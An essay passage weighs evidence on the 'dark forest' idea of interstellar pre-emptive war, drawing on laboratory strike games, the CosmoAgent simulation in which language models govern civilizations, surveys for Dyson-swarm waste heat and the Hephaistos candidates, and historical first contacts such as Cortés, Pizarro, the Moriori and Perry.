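Theories of the first strike predict how parties with given aims and fears would behave. Researchers can test some of these predictions by pairing strangers in a laboratory and giving both a way to hurt the other at little loss to themselves. They can also simulate whole civilizations on a computer. The laboratory games are better evidence because the players decide for themselves, while simulated civilizations follow rules their designers chose.

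### The pre-emptive strike game

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) studied whether people attack out of fear when neither side gains anything by attacking. In the game they designed, as described in *What Lies Beneath*, a popular summary on the psychology website Hey Sigmund, each of two players can press a red button. A player who presses it loses 100 points, while the other player loses 1,000 points and can no longer press their own button. If neither presses, both finish with 1,500 points, the best result either can get.

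These payoffs match the earlier worked example of the Hobbesian trap. A player who strikes ends with 1,400 points and a victim ends with 500. If peace counts as 1 and being attacked as 0, a successful strike is worth 0.9, the value used there. A player who thinks the other will press with probability p can expect 1,500 − 1,000p points from waiting and 1,400 from pressing in time, so she should press if p is above 10%. If both might reach for the button at once, and each is equally likely to be faster, pressing is worth

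(1 − p) × 1,400 + p × (1,400 + 500)/2 = 1,400 − 450p,

and the threshold rises to 100/550, or about 18%.

Simunovic and colleagues found that a potential threat was enough to make a significant proportion of players attack. Hey Sigmund describes the result more strongly, reporting that most players struck first when they thought the other player could attack.

In her thesis *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic argues that a threat can provoke an attack even when it is unreasonable to expect the other side to carry it out. She describes staying passive as clearly the choice that earns the most, which is true for the two players taken together. But the best choice for one player depends on how often other people press. If more than about a fifth of them do, pressing earns more on average, and a player's fear is justified.

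Players might also press out of spite, the wish to harm someone even if it also harms oneself. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) describes a follow-up with 176 participants, in which people attacked out of fear, not spite. The experimenters used minimal groups, which have no history or shared interests and differ only by a trivial label. As in 2013, participants attacked members of the other group no more often than members of their own. A label alone does not seem to make a stranger more frightening. Two civilizations would differ in far more than a label, however, and experiments with minimal groups cannot show how people would treat someone whose motives they could not guess.

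Civilizations would also decide collectively. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, ran three experiments on groups. In one, participants facing a potential threat felt intense fear and hope, but this did not change how often they struck. The other two experiments added punishment and leadership, respectively. Participants again felt intense fear and hope, but this time they tended to attack first. Institutions that help a group act together may therefore also make it quicker to strike, although a laboratory group is a very simplified model of a government.

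The pre-emptive strike game probably understates one danger of collective decisions. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier studies which found that belonging to a group activates greed, but greed cannot affect the result of this game because an attacker never gains any points. Groups might attack more often if they could also seize what the other side owned.

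### Fear without malice

In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) designed a harsher game that lasts many rounds. Two players accumulate earnings, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer deactivate the attacker. The experiment had four versions to separate spite, the fear of spite and trust. Abbink and de Haan found no pure spite, but a strong fear of it. Mutual trust could reduce hostility considerably.

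In the earlier example of the Hobbesian trap, fear spread from the 12% of civilizations that preferred a successful strike to peace. Abbink and de Haan found strong fear without any such minority, so two civilizations could fear each other even if no hostile civilization had ever existed.

Repetition can increase or reduce that fear. If a player thinks the other has a 1% chance of striking in each round, the chance of an attack within 30 rounds is 26%, so striking early looks safer. But every quiet round is evidence that the other player is peaceful. Interstellar neighbours would collect such evidence slowly because of light lag.

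In both games a strike always works and the victim cannot hit back. Theory predicts the most pre-emption under these conditions, so the results do not count against Korhonen's case for deterrence. An experimenter could test his argument by letting some strikes fail. Suppose half the strikes in the pre-emptive strike game failed, leaving the victim unharmed and the attacker with 500 points. Pressing would then earn at most (1,400 + 500)/2 = 950 points on average. Waiting would earn an average of 1,000 even against someone certain to press, so a player should never press. If people kept pressing anyway, it would suggest that fear drives them more than calculation does, and that hidden second-strike forces would protect a civilization less than Korhonen hopes.

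### Bargaining with a rising power

Fearon's main example of a commitment problem is a declining power that fights now because it expects worse terms later. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) turns this into a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, the rising power offers a division and the declining power accepts it or fights. The rising power's chance of winning a fight increases between the stages.

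Declining powers started fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising power could commit itself. Communication and repeated interaction also made war less likely. High fighting costs almost eliminated war in some cases, depending on what the rising power offered in the first stage.

Light lag would remove much of the benefit of communication and repeated interaction. Slow shifts in power and high fighting costs are more likely between galaxies than between young civilizations around neighbouring stars. The experiment therefore supports Fearon's reasoning and suggests that preventive war is a greater danger for humanity's first interstellar settlements than for civilizations in distant galaxies.

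### How far laboratory results travel

A player in these experiments can lose 1,000 points, but a civilization that misjudges its neighbour might be destroyed. Higher stakes could push the results either way, because they make people more afraid of being attacked and also more afraid of provoking someone who can retaliate. No ethical experiment could settle which fear would matter more.

The players also know much more about each other than civilizations would. Each can guess how frightened the other is by imagining herself in the same position, but this could be badly misleading between minds that evolved separately. The experimenter also tells both players what the other can do, what an attack costs and what it achieves. Real neighbours would have to work these things out from light that left its source years earlier, and might not know whether the other side had any weapons at all.

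The laboratory evidence is strongest on which motives matter most. In these games, people attacked strangers mainly out of fear, and they attacked less when they trusted each other. The percentages depend on the payoffs the experimenters chose.

### Simulated civilizations

*What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (Xue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes CosmoAgent, a simulation in which large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, govern civilizations. Each civilization has five resources: military capability, technology, production, consumption and storage. In every round, the model chooses a worldview (pacifism, militarism or isolationism) and decides how fast each resource will grow, how to act towards any civilization it has discovered, and whether to mobilize for war. A second AI agent, the "secretary", checks that each decision follows the rules.

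In one experiment, Earth meets three or five other civilizations, at least one of them militarist, over ten rounds. Xue and colleagues conclude that the simulation supports the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning against revealing Earth's existence to aliens. But they programmed militarists to attack any weaker civilization they discover "with absolute certainty", and the militarists' instructions include the sentence "we must strike first, or we will be eliminated." The simulation therefore assumes what the dark forest argument tries to prove.

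The rules also favour attackers in less obvious ways. A war of annihilation requires at least twice the target's military strength. In one round, a civilization that starts to cooperate can multiply its military strength by at most 1.6, while one that mobilizes can multiply it by 3.5. If they start equal, the mobilizer is 3.5/1.6 ≈ 2.2 times as strong after one round and can destroy its partner. Without mobilizing, a civilization can multiply its strength by at most 2.5 a round, and even at that rate it falls to the mobilizer's attack after three rounds.

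The winner also takes half of the victim's non-military resources, so war can pay. Millidge and Wiblin expect that war between galaxies would not. The instructions warn attackers that war weakens them and may provoke other civilizations to retaliate, as Korhonen expects. But they give defenders no hidden reserves and no benefit from distance except the delay in information.

It seems more surprising that isolationist civilizations watched their neighbours for a while and then approached the ones that seemed harmless, instead of staying hidden. Xue and colleagues interpret this as a careful balance between safety and the benefits of cooperation, but the instructions suggest a simpler explanation. Once a civilization has discovered another, it must express friendliness, offer cooperation, reject cooperation or launch a war of annihilation. Staying silent, the main strategy in the dark forest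 theory, is not an option. An isolationist that wanted to avoid attention may have chosen friendliness as the least risky option.

### Light lag in the simulation

Xue and colleagues also compared civilizations that receive news of each other immediately with those that receive it some rounds late. Without delay, militarists declared war as soon as they met someone. With delay, they still attacked less developed civilizations directly, but mobilized first against equal or stronger ones. The pause gave a peaceful target time to arm itself or find allies, although the gap between them widened if the target did neither.

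The table gives the percentage of decisions that differed between the two conditions, for two models made by OpenAI.

| Model and worldview | Action towards others | Mobilization | Choice of worldview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pacifist | 21% | 56% | 11% |
| GPT-4, militarist | 62% | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-4, isolationist | 49% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, pacifist | 9% | 13% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5, militarist | 37% | 22% | 8% |
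| GPT-3.5, isolationist | 18% | 17% | 30% |

The militarists' caution fits Korhonen's argument that old information makes an attack risky. But the instructions tell every civilization that its target may have become stronger since the last report, so the models did not have to work this out. The percentages do not show whether decisions became more or less peaceful. Some of the changes in the table may be due to chance, because language models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and Xue and colleagues do not report how often decisions would differ between two runs without any delay.

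GPT-4 changed its actions towards others far more often than the older GPT-3.5, whatever its worldview, even though both faced the same rules and delays. A simulation of this kind therefore measures the behaviour of a particular language model at least as much as the effects of distance. Language models learn that behaviour from human writing. Xue and colleagues acknowledge an Earth-centred bias, and they named their civilizations after ones in science fiction, including Klingons, Vulcans and the Three-Body civilization from the series to which *The Dark Forest* belongs. A model trained on those stories may be reproducing their plots.

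To check the simulation's realism, Xue and colleagues compared its growth in production with the history of economic output on Earth and found a similar pattern. But the rules multiply every resource by a factor greater than one in each round, so production has to grow exponentially, and the match is not evidence that the simulated diplomacy is realistic.

### Do peaceful civilizations outlast aggressive ones?

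Korhonen draws the opposite lesson from older simulations. He writes that they suggest cooperative, "pacifistic" civilizations tend to outcompete aggressive ones in the long run, and that aggressors may be at a disadvantage against peaceful but vigilant groups even when retaliation is delayed. One of his sources, a 1994 study of collective security by Cusack and Stoll, is about states on Earth.

That result depends on this vigilance, because the peaceful side wins by combining against anyone who attacks. States that share a planet can do this quickly enough to save the victim, but between stars even help from a nearby ally would arrive years or decades too late. Korhonen concedes that allies could rarely save one another from a surprise attack, though he thinks they would still have an interest in acting together against the attacker afterwards.

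Collective security between stars would therefore work mainly by deterrence, and only if a potential attacker believed that others were watching. CosmoAgent's instructions include a warning about collective retaliation, but militarists are also told that they will be eliminated if they don't strike first. The two kinds of simulation produce different results on aggression largely because their designers made different assumptions about whether it goes unpunished.

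## Astronomical observation: what a silent sky says about war

Real civilizations, if they exist, should leave traces that do not depend on the rules of a simulation. Astronomers have searched for one such trace, the heat from very large energy use, and have confirmed no cases.

### Waste heat from galaxies

The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in 1960 that a civilization cannot use energy without giving off heat. A Dyson swarm at about Earth's temperature would absorb its star's visible light and give off the same energy as infrared light, mostly at wavelengths around 10 micrometres. A galaxy full of swarms would therefore look too dim in visible light and too bright in infrared. Astronomers write the energy balance as

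α + ε = γ + ν′,

with every term measured as a share of the galaxy's starlight. Here α is the starlight the civilization absorbs, ε the energy it generates in other ways, γ its waste heat, and ν′ the energy it sends away in other forms, such as radio. Searches usually assume that ε and ν′ are negligible, so that γ equals α. A galaxy at war might break that assumption, because energy fired at an enemy does not become heat at home.

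*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) reports a search of about 100,000 galaxies using data from WISE, a NASA infrared satellite. The only earlier peer-reviewed search had covered 163. Griffith and colleagues found no galaxy that turned more than 85% of its starlight into infrared. Fifty might have turned more than half, but dust around newborn stars does the same thing, and they presume that it explains all fifty. For a civilization that relied on another energy source, the limit on energy use is much looser, at 5.7 times its galaxy's starlight.

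Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, studied far fewer galaxies in much more detail. They modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black hole of 129 nearby galaxies, using brightness measurements in 24 bands from ultraviolet to infrared. To find out how small a swarm they could detect, they added artificial swarms to the data and ran the model again. In old galaxies with little star formation, they could detect swarms that absorbed as little as 4–5% of the starlight, but in dusty spirals like the Milky Way a swarm had to absorb about 20% or more. They could fit the light of all 129 galaxies without a swarm.

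A search that finds nothing still limits how common its target can be. If astronomers examine N galaxies and would have noticed the target in any of them, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/N of all galaxies contain it. For Griffith and colleagues' sample, that means fewer than one galaxy in 33,000 turns more than 85% of its starlight into heat. Curtis and colleagues set a weaker limit, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies (about one in 40) have swarms that absorb a quarter of their starlight.

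*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) applies the same rule to about 20,000 galaxies and sets limits of 1.7–2.9% of starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that these figures assume every galaxy is as bright as the Milky Way. The survey also leaves out galaxies that resemble starbursts or active black holes, which might exclude a real civilization.

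Radio searches set a tighter limit, but only on civilizations that broadcast by radio. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) estimates that at most about one moderately large galaxy in a million contains a civilization whose combined broadcasts have the power of a Type III civilization.

### The Hephaistos candidates

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looks for swarms around single stars in the Milky Way. The second *Project Hephaistos* paper (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars within 1,000 light-years and picked out seven, labelled A to G. All are red dwarfs with more infrared light than they should have. The excess would fit swarms at 100 to 275 kelvin that absorb 7–17% of the star's light. The third paper (Korn, Suazo and colleagues, 2026) added three similar stars, H to J, and found all ten to be ordinary adult red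 dwarfs. Young stars often have a disk of warm dust, which also gives off infrared light, but these stars show no sign of youth.

Another possible cause is a galaxy far behind the star. WISE blurs infrared light over 6 to 12 arcseconds, so the light of a dusty galaxy can merge with that of a star almost in front of it. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the stars, which was suspicious because red dwarfs are rarely strong radio sources. The James Webb Space Telescope, which resolves much finer detail than WISE, observed two others in 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth paper, found that each star's extra infrared light came from a galaxy about one arcsecond from the star. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project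 Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared older images of the remaining stars.

| Candidate | What the follow-up found | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images and spectra show a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away | Explained |
| G | Radio telescopes show an active galaxy more than 5 arcseconds away | Explained |
| B | Radio source in line with the star, and infrared light off-centre | Background source very likely |
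| C | Faint companion 3.6 arcseconds away | Background source very likely |
| A | Radio source about 5 arcseconds away | Background source suspected |
| F, H, J | Marginal signs of a background source | Open |
| I | No obvious sign | Open |

The lack of any sign of a background source for candidate I is weak evidence that there isn't one. Ren and colleagues found no obvious sign of one for candidate D either, and later observations with Webb showed a galaxy there.

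Suazo and colleagues had expected only two or three such coincidences among the 200,000 stars that WISE detects at its longer wavelengths, because they estimated that about 1.2 in every 100,000 stars have a suitable galaxy close behind them. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may detect some of those 200,000 stars only because a galaxy is behind them. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. That figure is too high, because many of the galaxies would also be visible at other wavelengths and the search would have rejected those stars. But Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dust-covered galaxies could explain all seven original candidates.

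*An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (September 2026) describes a similar case, a star whose infrared excess appears in every usable WISE exposure. A known neighbour 6.1 arcseconds away cannot explain the excess, but the WISE data cannot rule out a hidden source almost directly behind the star.

### Four explanations for the silence

The simplest explanation for the silence is that nobody near us builds on a large scale. Griffith and colleagues cite a survey of 365 Sun-like stars within about 80 light-years that found no nearly complete Dyson swarm. Curtis and colleagues argue that settlers moving at only 0.1% to 1% of light speed would cross a galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. They therefore expect nearly every galaxy to be either unsettled or fully settled, and astronomers have found no fully settled ones.

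All these searches would miss small civilizations. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy next to ours, using their method to look for humanity. The astronomer could confidently detect humanity only after it had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light-years of the Sun. *Against the Empire* (2008) suggests that Type III civilizations may be missing because none has had time to form, or because most civilizations never build empires. If so, war between galaxies would be rare, but a civilization without an empire could still attack a neighbouring star.

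A second explanation is the dark forest hypothesis, that civilizations stay silent out of fear. A large civilization would struggle to hide, because it can lower the temperature of its waste heat but cannot get rid of the heat. In 2016, the astronomer Brian Lacki looked for the extreme case, a galaxy behind a screen barely warmer than the cosmic microwave background, and found none in a search covering about three million galaxies. Civilizations that hide probably have to stay small, but they could still be dangerous. A swarm that collected a millionth of the Sun's output would be far too faint for WISE to detect, yet with a perfectly efficient launcher it could fire a one-tonne projectile at 99% of light speed every 1.4 seconds.

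An old and powerful civilization may also be keeping the peace, which could be what Jebari and Asker have in mind when they argue that something may prevent attacks. But peace alone should lead to more visible construction, because civilizations with nothing to fear could build openly. To explain the silence, the peacekeeper would also have to forbid visible construction and live unobtrusively itself, as Vinding's quiet expansionists do. Astronomers cannot distinguish such a power from empty space, but they could find evidence against it. A single confirmed swarm that had stood for a long time would suggest that nobody forbids building or attacks builders.

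Finally, expanding civilizations may exist whose light has not reached us, as the grabby aliens model predicts. If one began to spread 500 million years ago from a galaxy a billion light-years away, we would see no sign of it for another 500 million years. At 90% of light speed, its frontier would arrive about 110 million years after the first light. This explanation predicts the same sky today as the first, but it also implies that humanity's descendants will eventually have neighbours.

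### Earth's survival

Earth's history provides a test of the dark forest hypothesis. In Liu's comparison, quoted by Naudé, the hunter fires at any life he finds, even "a delicate infant". Earth's air has contained plenty of oxygen for hundreds of millions of years, and plants have covered its continents for about 400 million. A good enough telescope could detect both from far away. A hunter on the other side of the Milky Way would need at most about 210,000 years to see the plants and hit the planet with a projectile at 90% of light speed, but Earth has survived for about 1,900 times that long since plants covered its continents.

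Wiblin, drawing on Millidge's analysis, calls this good evidence that no Type III civilization near our galaxy wants to eliminate competitors. By the same calculation, plants have been visible long enough for such a projectile to arrive from up to 190 million light-years away.

One reply is that only those on surviving planets can wonder whether hunters exist. This is true both in a universe without hunters and in one where hunters destroy 999 of every 1,000 living planets before intelligence evolves. Under the self-sampling assumption, our survival therefore favours neither possibility. Under the self-indication assumption, which weights each possibility by the number of observers like us, it favours a universe without hunters by 1,000 to 1.

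This selection effect weakens Wiblin's claim less, because that claim is about our own region. Suppose hunters patrol half of the universe, and for every intelligent species there, 1,000 live in the other, safe half. Any species should then think it almost certainly lives in the safe half, whichever assumption it uses.

The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is also evidence about whether hunters destroy living planets. If they destroyed half of all visibly living planets every ten million years, most surviving intelligent species would come from planets where intelligence appeared soon after life became visible. On Earth it took hundreds of millions of years. The strength of this evidence depends on whether intelligence could have evolved much faster, which nobody knows.

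Another reply is that technology provokes an attack and life alone does not. Living planets might be common and nearly all harmless, and each strike could reveal the striker. In Naudé's first game, too, the neighbour strikes only after a broadcast. If hunters wait for technology, Earth's long survival is almost no evidence about them. Humanity has used radio for little more than a century, so a projectile launched in reply at 90% of light speed could have arrived by now only from within about 50 light-years.

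Waiting for signals before attacking fits badly with another premise of the dark forest argument, that a weak civilization may suddenly become dangerous. A projectile from a hunter 1,000 light-years away would arrive about 2,100 years after humanity sent its first signals. A hunter that feared rapid progress should strike while a planet has only plants and animals, unless the hunter already has weapons stationed nearby. Earth's survival is therefore strong evidence against the existence of hunters that attack all life, weaker evidence against those that keep watch from close by, and almost no evidence against distant hunters willing to risk waiting.

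### Would a war between galaxies be visible?

The energies in Millidge's scenario suggest that most of the fighting in a war between galaxies would not be conspicuous from far away, although Wiblin expects a long campaign against another galaxy to be "super visible across the observable universe". In three days the Sun gives off enough energy to break up Earth. A typical supernova emits about ten billion times that much energy as light, so nobody watching from a third galaxy would notice the loss of a planet. Even launching a quintillion projectiles would use only seconds of a Type III civilization's energy output.

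The lasers would also be hard to see. A beam in nearly empty space is invisible from the side. Millidge's attacker fires about 10³⁵ watts, or 0.25% of a Type III civilization's power. If the lasers wasted as much energy as they emitted, the extra heat would also be about 0.25% of the galaxy's output, and Curtis and colleagues can only detect waste heat of at least 4–5%. The two sides' ordinary industry would be much easier to detect than their war.

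A war that consumed a large share of a galaxy's energy could dim the galaxy without making it unusually bright in infrared. If a civilization captured half of the galaxy's starlight and fired all of it away, for example, ν′ would be 0.5 and γ close to zero. A search for excess infrared would miss this galaxy, but Curtis and colleagues suggest also looking for galaxies with less starlight than their mass implies, which might find it.

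Even then, astronomers would struggle to recognize a war. It would last for millions of years, so over decades they would see only an odd galaxy that hardly changed. Natural processes can also resemble technology. Curtis and colleagues tested the galaxy M77, where dust surrounds a bright central black hole. When they allowed for a swarm, their model assigned it 18% of the starlight, or 10% once they removed the galaxy's centre. They attribute the signal to the black hole. Swarms can also be mistaken for natural processes. When they added artificial swarms to massive old galaxies but left swarms out of the model, it attributed the heat to recent star formation, at up to 40 times the true rate.

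The empty sky is therefore evidence against Type III civilizations in the surveyed galaxies, and so against wars between them, as of the time the light left. It provides almost no evidence about war between neighbouring stars. A one-tonne projectile hitting a planet at 90% of light speed releases less energy than the Sun emits in a millionth of a second, and no telescope on Earth could see that impact even at the nearest star.

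## The historical record: first contacts between human societies

No contact between interstellar civilizations is known, but human societies have often met for the first time. In a 2010 television documentary, Stephen Hawking compared a visit by aliens with Columbus's landing in America, which "didn't turn out well for the Native Americans" (Heussner 2010, *Stephen Hawking*, ABC News). *The Enigma of Contact* (Centauri Dreams, 2010) quotes more of his reasoning, in which he imagined aliens who had used up their home planet and lived in massive ships, looking for worlds to conquer and colonize. Opponents of sending messages to the stars often repeat the comparison.

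How much it tells us depends on why the European conquests succeeded, and on whether the same causes would operate between stars.

### Three conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. The Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, fought him and then joined him. In November he entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of perhaps 200,000 people, and took its ruler Moctezuma captive. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in mid-1520, killing hundreds, and the survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala.

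Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 900 Spaniards. Estimates of his Indigenous allies range from tens of thousands to 200,000, so they outnumbered the Spaniards by at least dozens to one. Tlaxcalan porters also carried the timbers of 13 small warships over the mountains to the lake around the city. The city fell on 13 August, after almost three months.

The Royal Society of Canada's *Columbus and Pandemic Contagion* gives smallpox as the main reason for the fall of Tenochtitlan. In an Aztec account it quotes, many of the sick starved because there was often nobody to look after them. But smallpox also killed Tlaxcalans allied with the Spanish, including one of their rulers, so it does not by itself explain who won. The essay gives estimates of central Mexico's population before the conquest ranging from 4.5 million to 25.2 million. If about a million people remained a century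 later, a common estimate, the population fell by 78% on the lowest figure and 96% on the highest.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he met the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, in Peru, on 16 November 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother and had perhaps 80,000 soldiers camped nearby. Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma thirteen years earlier, while Atahualpa had probably never heard of Mexico. Atahualpa came into the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards attacked from hiding with guns, steel swords and horses, captured him, and by their own accounts killed at least 2,000 people without losing a soldier. They collected a huge ransom in gold and silver and executed him in 1533. Peoples the Incas had conquered then helped the Spaniards, but the last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

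The Moriori lived on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. Their ancestors had come from New Zealand three centuries or more earlier, and they followed a law that forbade killing. In late 1835, about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived on a European ship with guns, axes and clubs. Other tribes with guns had earlier pushed these Māori off their own land. The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, met in council, and the elders persuaded the younger men to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The Māori killed about 300 people and enslaved the rest. In 1862 only 101 Moriori were alive.

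### Three contacts without conquest

Norse sailors from Greenland reached North America around the year 1000 and called part of it Vinland. Tree rings show that they felled timber in Newfoundland in 1021. Two Icelandic sagas describe an attempt to settle, with 65 people in one and about 160 in the other. The settlers traded red cloth and milk for furs, then fought with the local people. Their leader decided that the land was good but that they would never be safe there, and they went home. The sagas date from the 13th century, so the details are uncertain, but it is fairly clear that the Norse were at a disadvantage. They had iron weapons but no guns or local allies, and their nearest base was a colony of a few thousand people at most, more than 1,000 kilometres away by sea.

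The Dutch traded with Japan for more than two centuries. From 1641, the Japanese government confined their merchants to Dejima, a small artificial island at Nagasaki, and controlled what they could buy, sell and preach. It had already expelled the Portuguese, whose missionaries it saw as a threat, and in 1640 it executed 61 members of a Portuguese delegation that asked to resume trade. The Dutch accepted the restrictions because the trade was profitable. They could not have conquered Japan, and the Japanese could have ended the trade at any time. Japanese scholars also learned from the Dutch, and in 1774 they published a translation of a Dutch anatomy book.

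The American naval officer Matthew Perry ended this arrangement without a battle. Michael Michaud, a retired American diplomat who has written widely on contact with aliens, presents the episode as an alternative to the story of Columbus. Perry reached the bay of Edo, now Tokyo, in July 1853 with four ships, demanded that Japan open its ports, and fired blank shots from his 73 cannons. He returned in February 1854 with ten ships and 1,600 men and secured a treaty after a month of negotiation. None of his interpreters spoke Japanese, so the two sides communicated in Dutch. Perry thought he was dealing with the emperor's representatives and did not know that a military ruler, the shogun, governed the country.

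Michaud concludes that strangers of unequal power need not fight. In terms of bargaining theory, Perry's display of force left little doubt about who would win a war, and his demands were small enough that it was better to accept them than to fight. Perry still coerced Japan, and the shogun's government fell within 15 years.

| Contact | Newcomers' main aim | Did local allies help them? | Did epidemics help them? | Outcome |
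|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–1521 | Gold, land | Yes | Yes | Conquest |
| Peru, from 1532 | Gold, land | Yes | Probably | Conquest |
| Chatham Islands, 1835 | Land | No | Not in the attack | Killing and enslavement |
| Vinland, about 1000 | Timber, furs, land | No | No | Withdrawal |
| Nagasaki, from 1641 | Trade | No | No | Trade on Japanese terms |
| Edo, 1853–1854 | Ports, trade | No | No | Treaty under threat |

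The Māori attack on the Moriori matters most for an interstellar comparison because it succeeded without local allies or an epidemic. The attackers needed only better weapons, a strong motive and victims who would not fight back.

### Disease

Epidemics did more than weapons to depopulate the Americas. Rowe's *Disease, Culture, and Transnationalism in the Americas* reports the view of the writers Charles Mann and Jared Diamond that diseases such as smallpox and influenza killed nearly 90% of the population, often spreading ahead of the conquerors.

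Smallpox and measles were slow to spread to the Americas. The first big smallpox outbreak there came in 1518 and the first measles in 1531–32, and neither disease reached California until the early 1800s. An infected sailor soon dies or recovers, and a small crew soon runs out of people to infect. A model by the researcher Blackmore, described in Nautilus, helps explain the delay. Columbus's first crossing from the Canary Islands took five weeks, whereas a ship travelling to Proxima Centauri at a tenth of light speed would take 42 years. Measles dies out in any isolated population of less than a few hundred thousand, so almost no crew could sustain it for that long.

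Microbes that evolved with one form of life would also probably be unable to infect life that arose independently. Disease could still matter if two biological branches of humanity met after a long separation. Tuberculosis, for example, can lie dormant in a person for decades, so it could survive in a small crew.

Indigenous scholars have also long contested the idea that disease acted separately from conquest, according to Bunk, a website about American history. It cites the historian Roxanne Dunbar-Ortiz, who connects deaths from disease to colonial policy. People are more likely to die of an infection if conquerors have driven them from their fields or forced them to work in mines. If this is right, some of the deaths that look like bad luck with germs resulted from how the newcomers behaved, and conquerors could behave that way anywhere.

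### Allies, supplies and distant commanders

Cortés could recruit the Tlaxcalans because he could talk to them. A shipwrecked Spaniard translated between Spanish and Maya, and an enslaved woman, Malintzin, translated between Maya and Nahuatl, the language of both the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans. Two interstellar civilizations with no common language would have no such interpreters, and help from a third civilization would arrive years or centuries late. The closest equivalent to Cortés's alliance would be a private deal, made by radio, between one civilization and a faction of another. In *Ten Decisions That Could Shake the World*, Michaud warns that a small group on Earth might keep a signal secret and answer it alone, and notes that missionaries often converted societies most effectively through their elites.

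Supply lines are a large part of why the Spanish conquered Mexico while the Norse abandoned Vinland. Ships from Cuba and Spain brought Cortés men, horses and gunpowder within weeks or months, and he took food from the country itself. The Norse had few people to draw on and could not live safely off the land. An interstellar army that had to bring everything with it would be worse off than the Norse. But a self-replicating probe that can mine asteroids needs no supplies from home, so whether supply limits an invader depends more on its technology than on the distance.

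Distance also weakened governments' control over their commanders. Cortés marched inland against the wishes of the governor of Cuba, who sent about a thousand men to arrest him in 1520. Cortés defeated their leader and persuaded most of them to join him. Michaud notes that Perry, too, had more freedom than a modern negotiator, because messages to Washington took so long. A commander at Proxima Centauri would wait years for an answer from Earth. Weak control over distant commanders is one of the features of these encounters most likely to recur between stars, and it would make a government's peaceful policy less reassuring to other civilizations.

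### Technical gaps and motives

The gap in weapons between interstellar civilizations could easily be larger than any between human societies. Guns that the Māori had acquired only in the previous few decades were enough to overwhelm the Moriori, and civilizations that arose independently could be millions of years apart. Michaud cautions that the gap may not be so large with the first civilization humans find, since present searches are best suited to detecting a society that uses radio much as we do. A small gap is also not always decisive, as the Norse discovered, and there would be no gap between the mature civilizations Millidge describes.

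The newcomers' motives carry over less well to contact between stars. The historian John Bakeless, cited in Nautilus, found that 14 of the 20 wars between 1878 and 1918 had economic motives closely connected with control of natural resources. Including wars of colonial conquest would raise the share. Gold was valuable enough for its weight to be worth shipping to Spain, but scarce materials are a poor reason for a raid between stars, as Korhonen argued. Land is a more plausible motive. In the blog post *Aliens*, Peter Turchin replied to a reader who doubted that Earth had anything aliens would want by calling the planet "prime real estate" for life with similar needs. The reader answered that for every such planet with a technological species there were probably a hundred without one, and that settlers would choose those.

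None of the three conquerors set out to remove a future threat. At Cajamarca, the badly outnumbered Spaniards probably struck first partly out of fear, but they had come for wealth. These cases therefore provide little evidence about the danger that the dark forest hypothesis describes. Writers usually turn to the Cold War for that.

### Contempt for strangers

Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, claims that wars between culturally dissimilar peoples are much more likely to end in atrocities and genocide than wars between similar ones. His explanation is that most people are reluctant to kill other humans, but find it easier once they can portray the enemy as not really human. Aliens would not be human, so he expects them to have few scruples about exterminating us if they evolved under pressures similar to ours.

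He presents this as a strong empirical pattern but gives no data for it in the post, and the cases above fit it only partly. The Māori and Moriori shared ancestors and spoke related languages. After Tenochtitlan fell, Cortés wrote that he could not stop his Indigenous allies from massacring its people, though he had an obvious reason to blame someone else. The allies and the victims had similar languages and gods. In Rwanda in 1994, killers and victims shared a language and a religion. Perry's officers, by contrast, considered the Japanese less civilized but killed none of them.

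Cultural distance also tends to go along with unequal power, so the pattern is hard to interpret. Distant conquerors often faced people who could not retaliate against their homes, and that may explain much of the cruelty. Separating the two causes would require comparing wars between equally matched sides with different cultures to wars between culturally similar sides with unequal power. If impunity matters more than contempt, hidden second-strike forces should protect a civilization even from neighbours that despise it. The minimal-group experiments, in which a different label did not provoke more attacks, also count slightly against Turchin.

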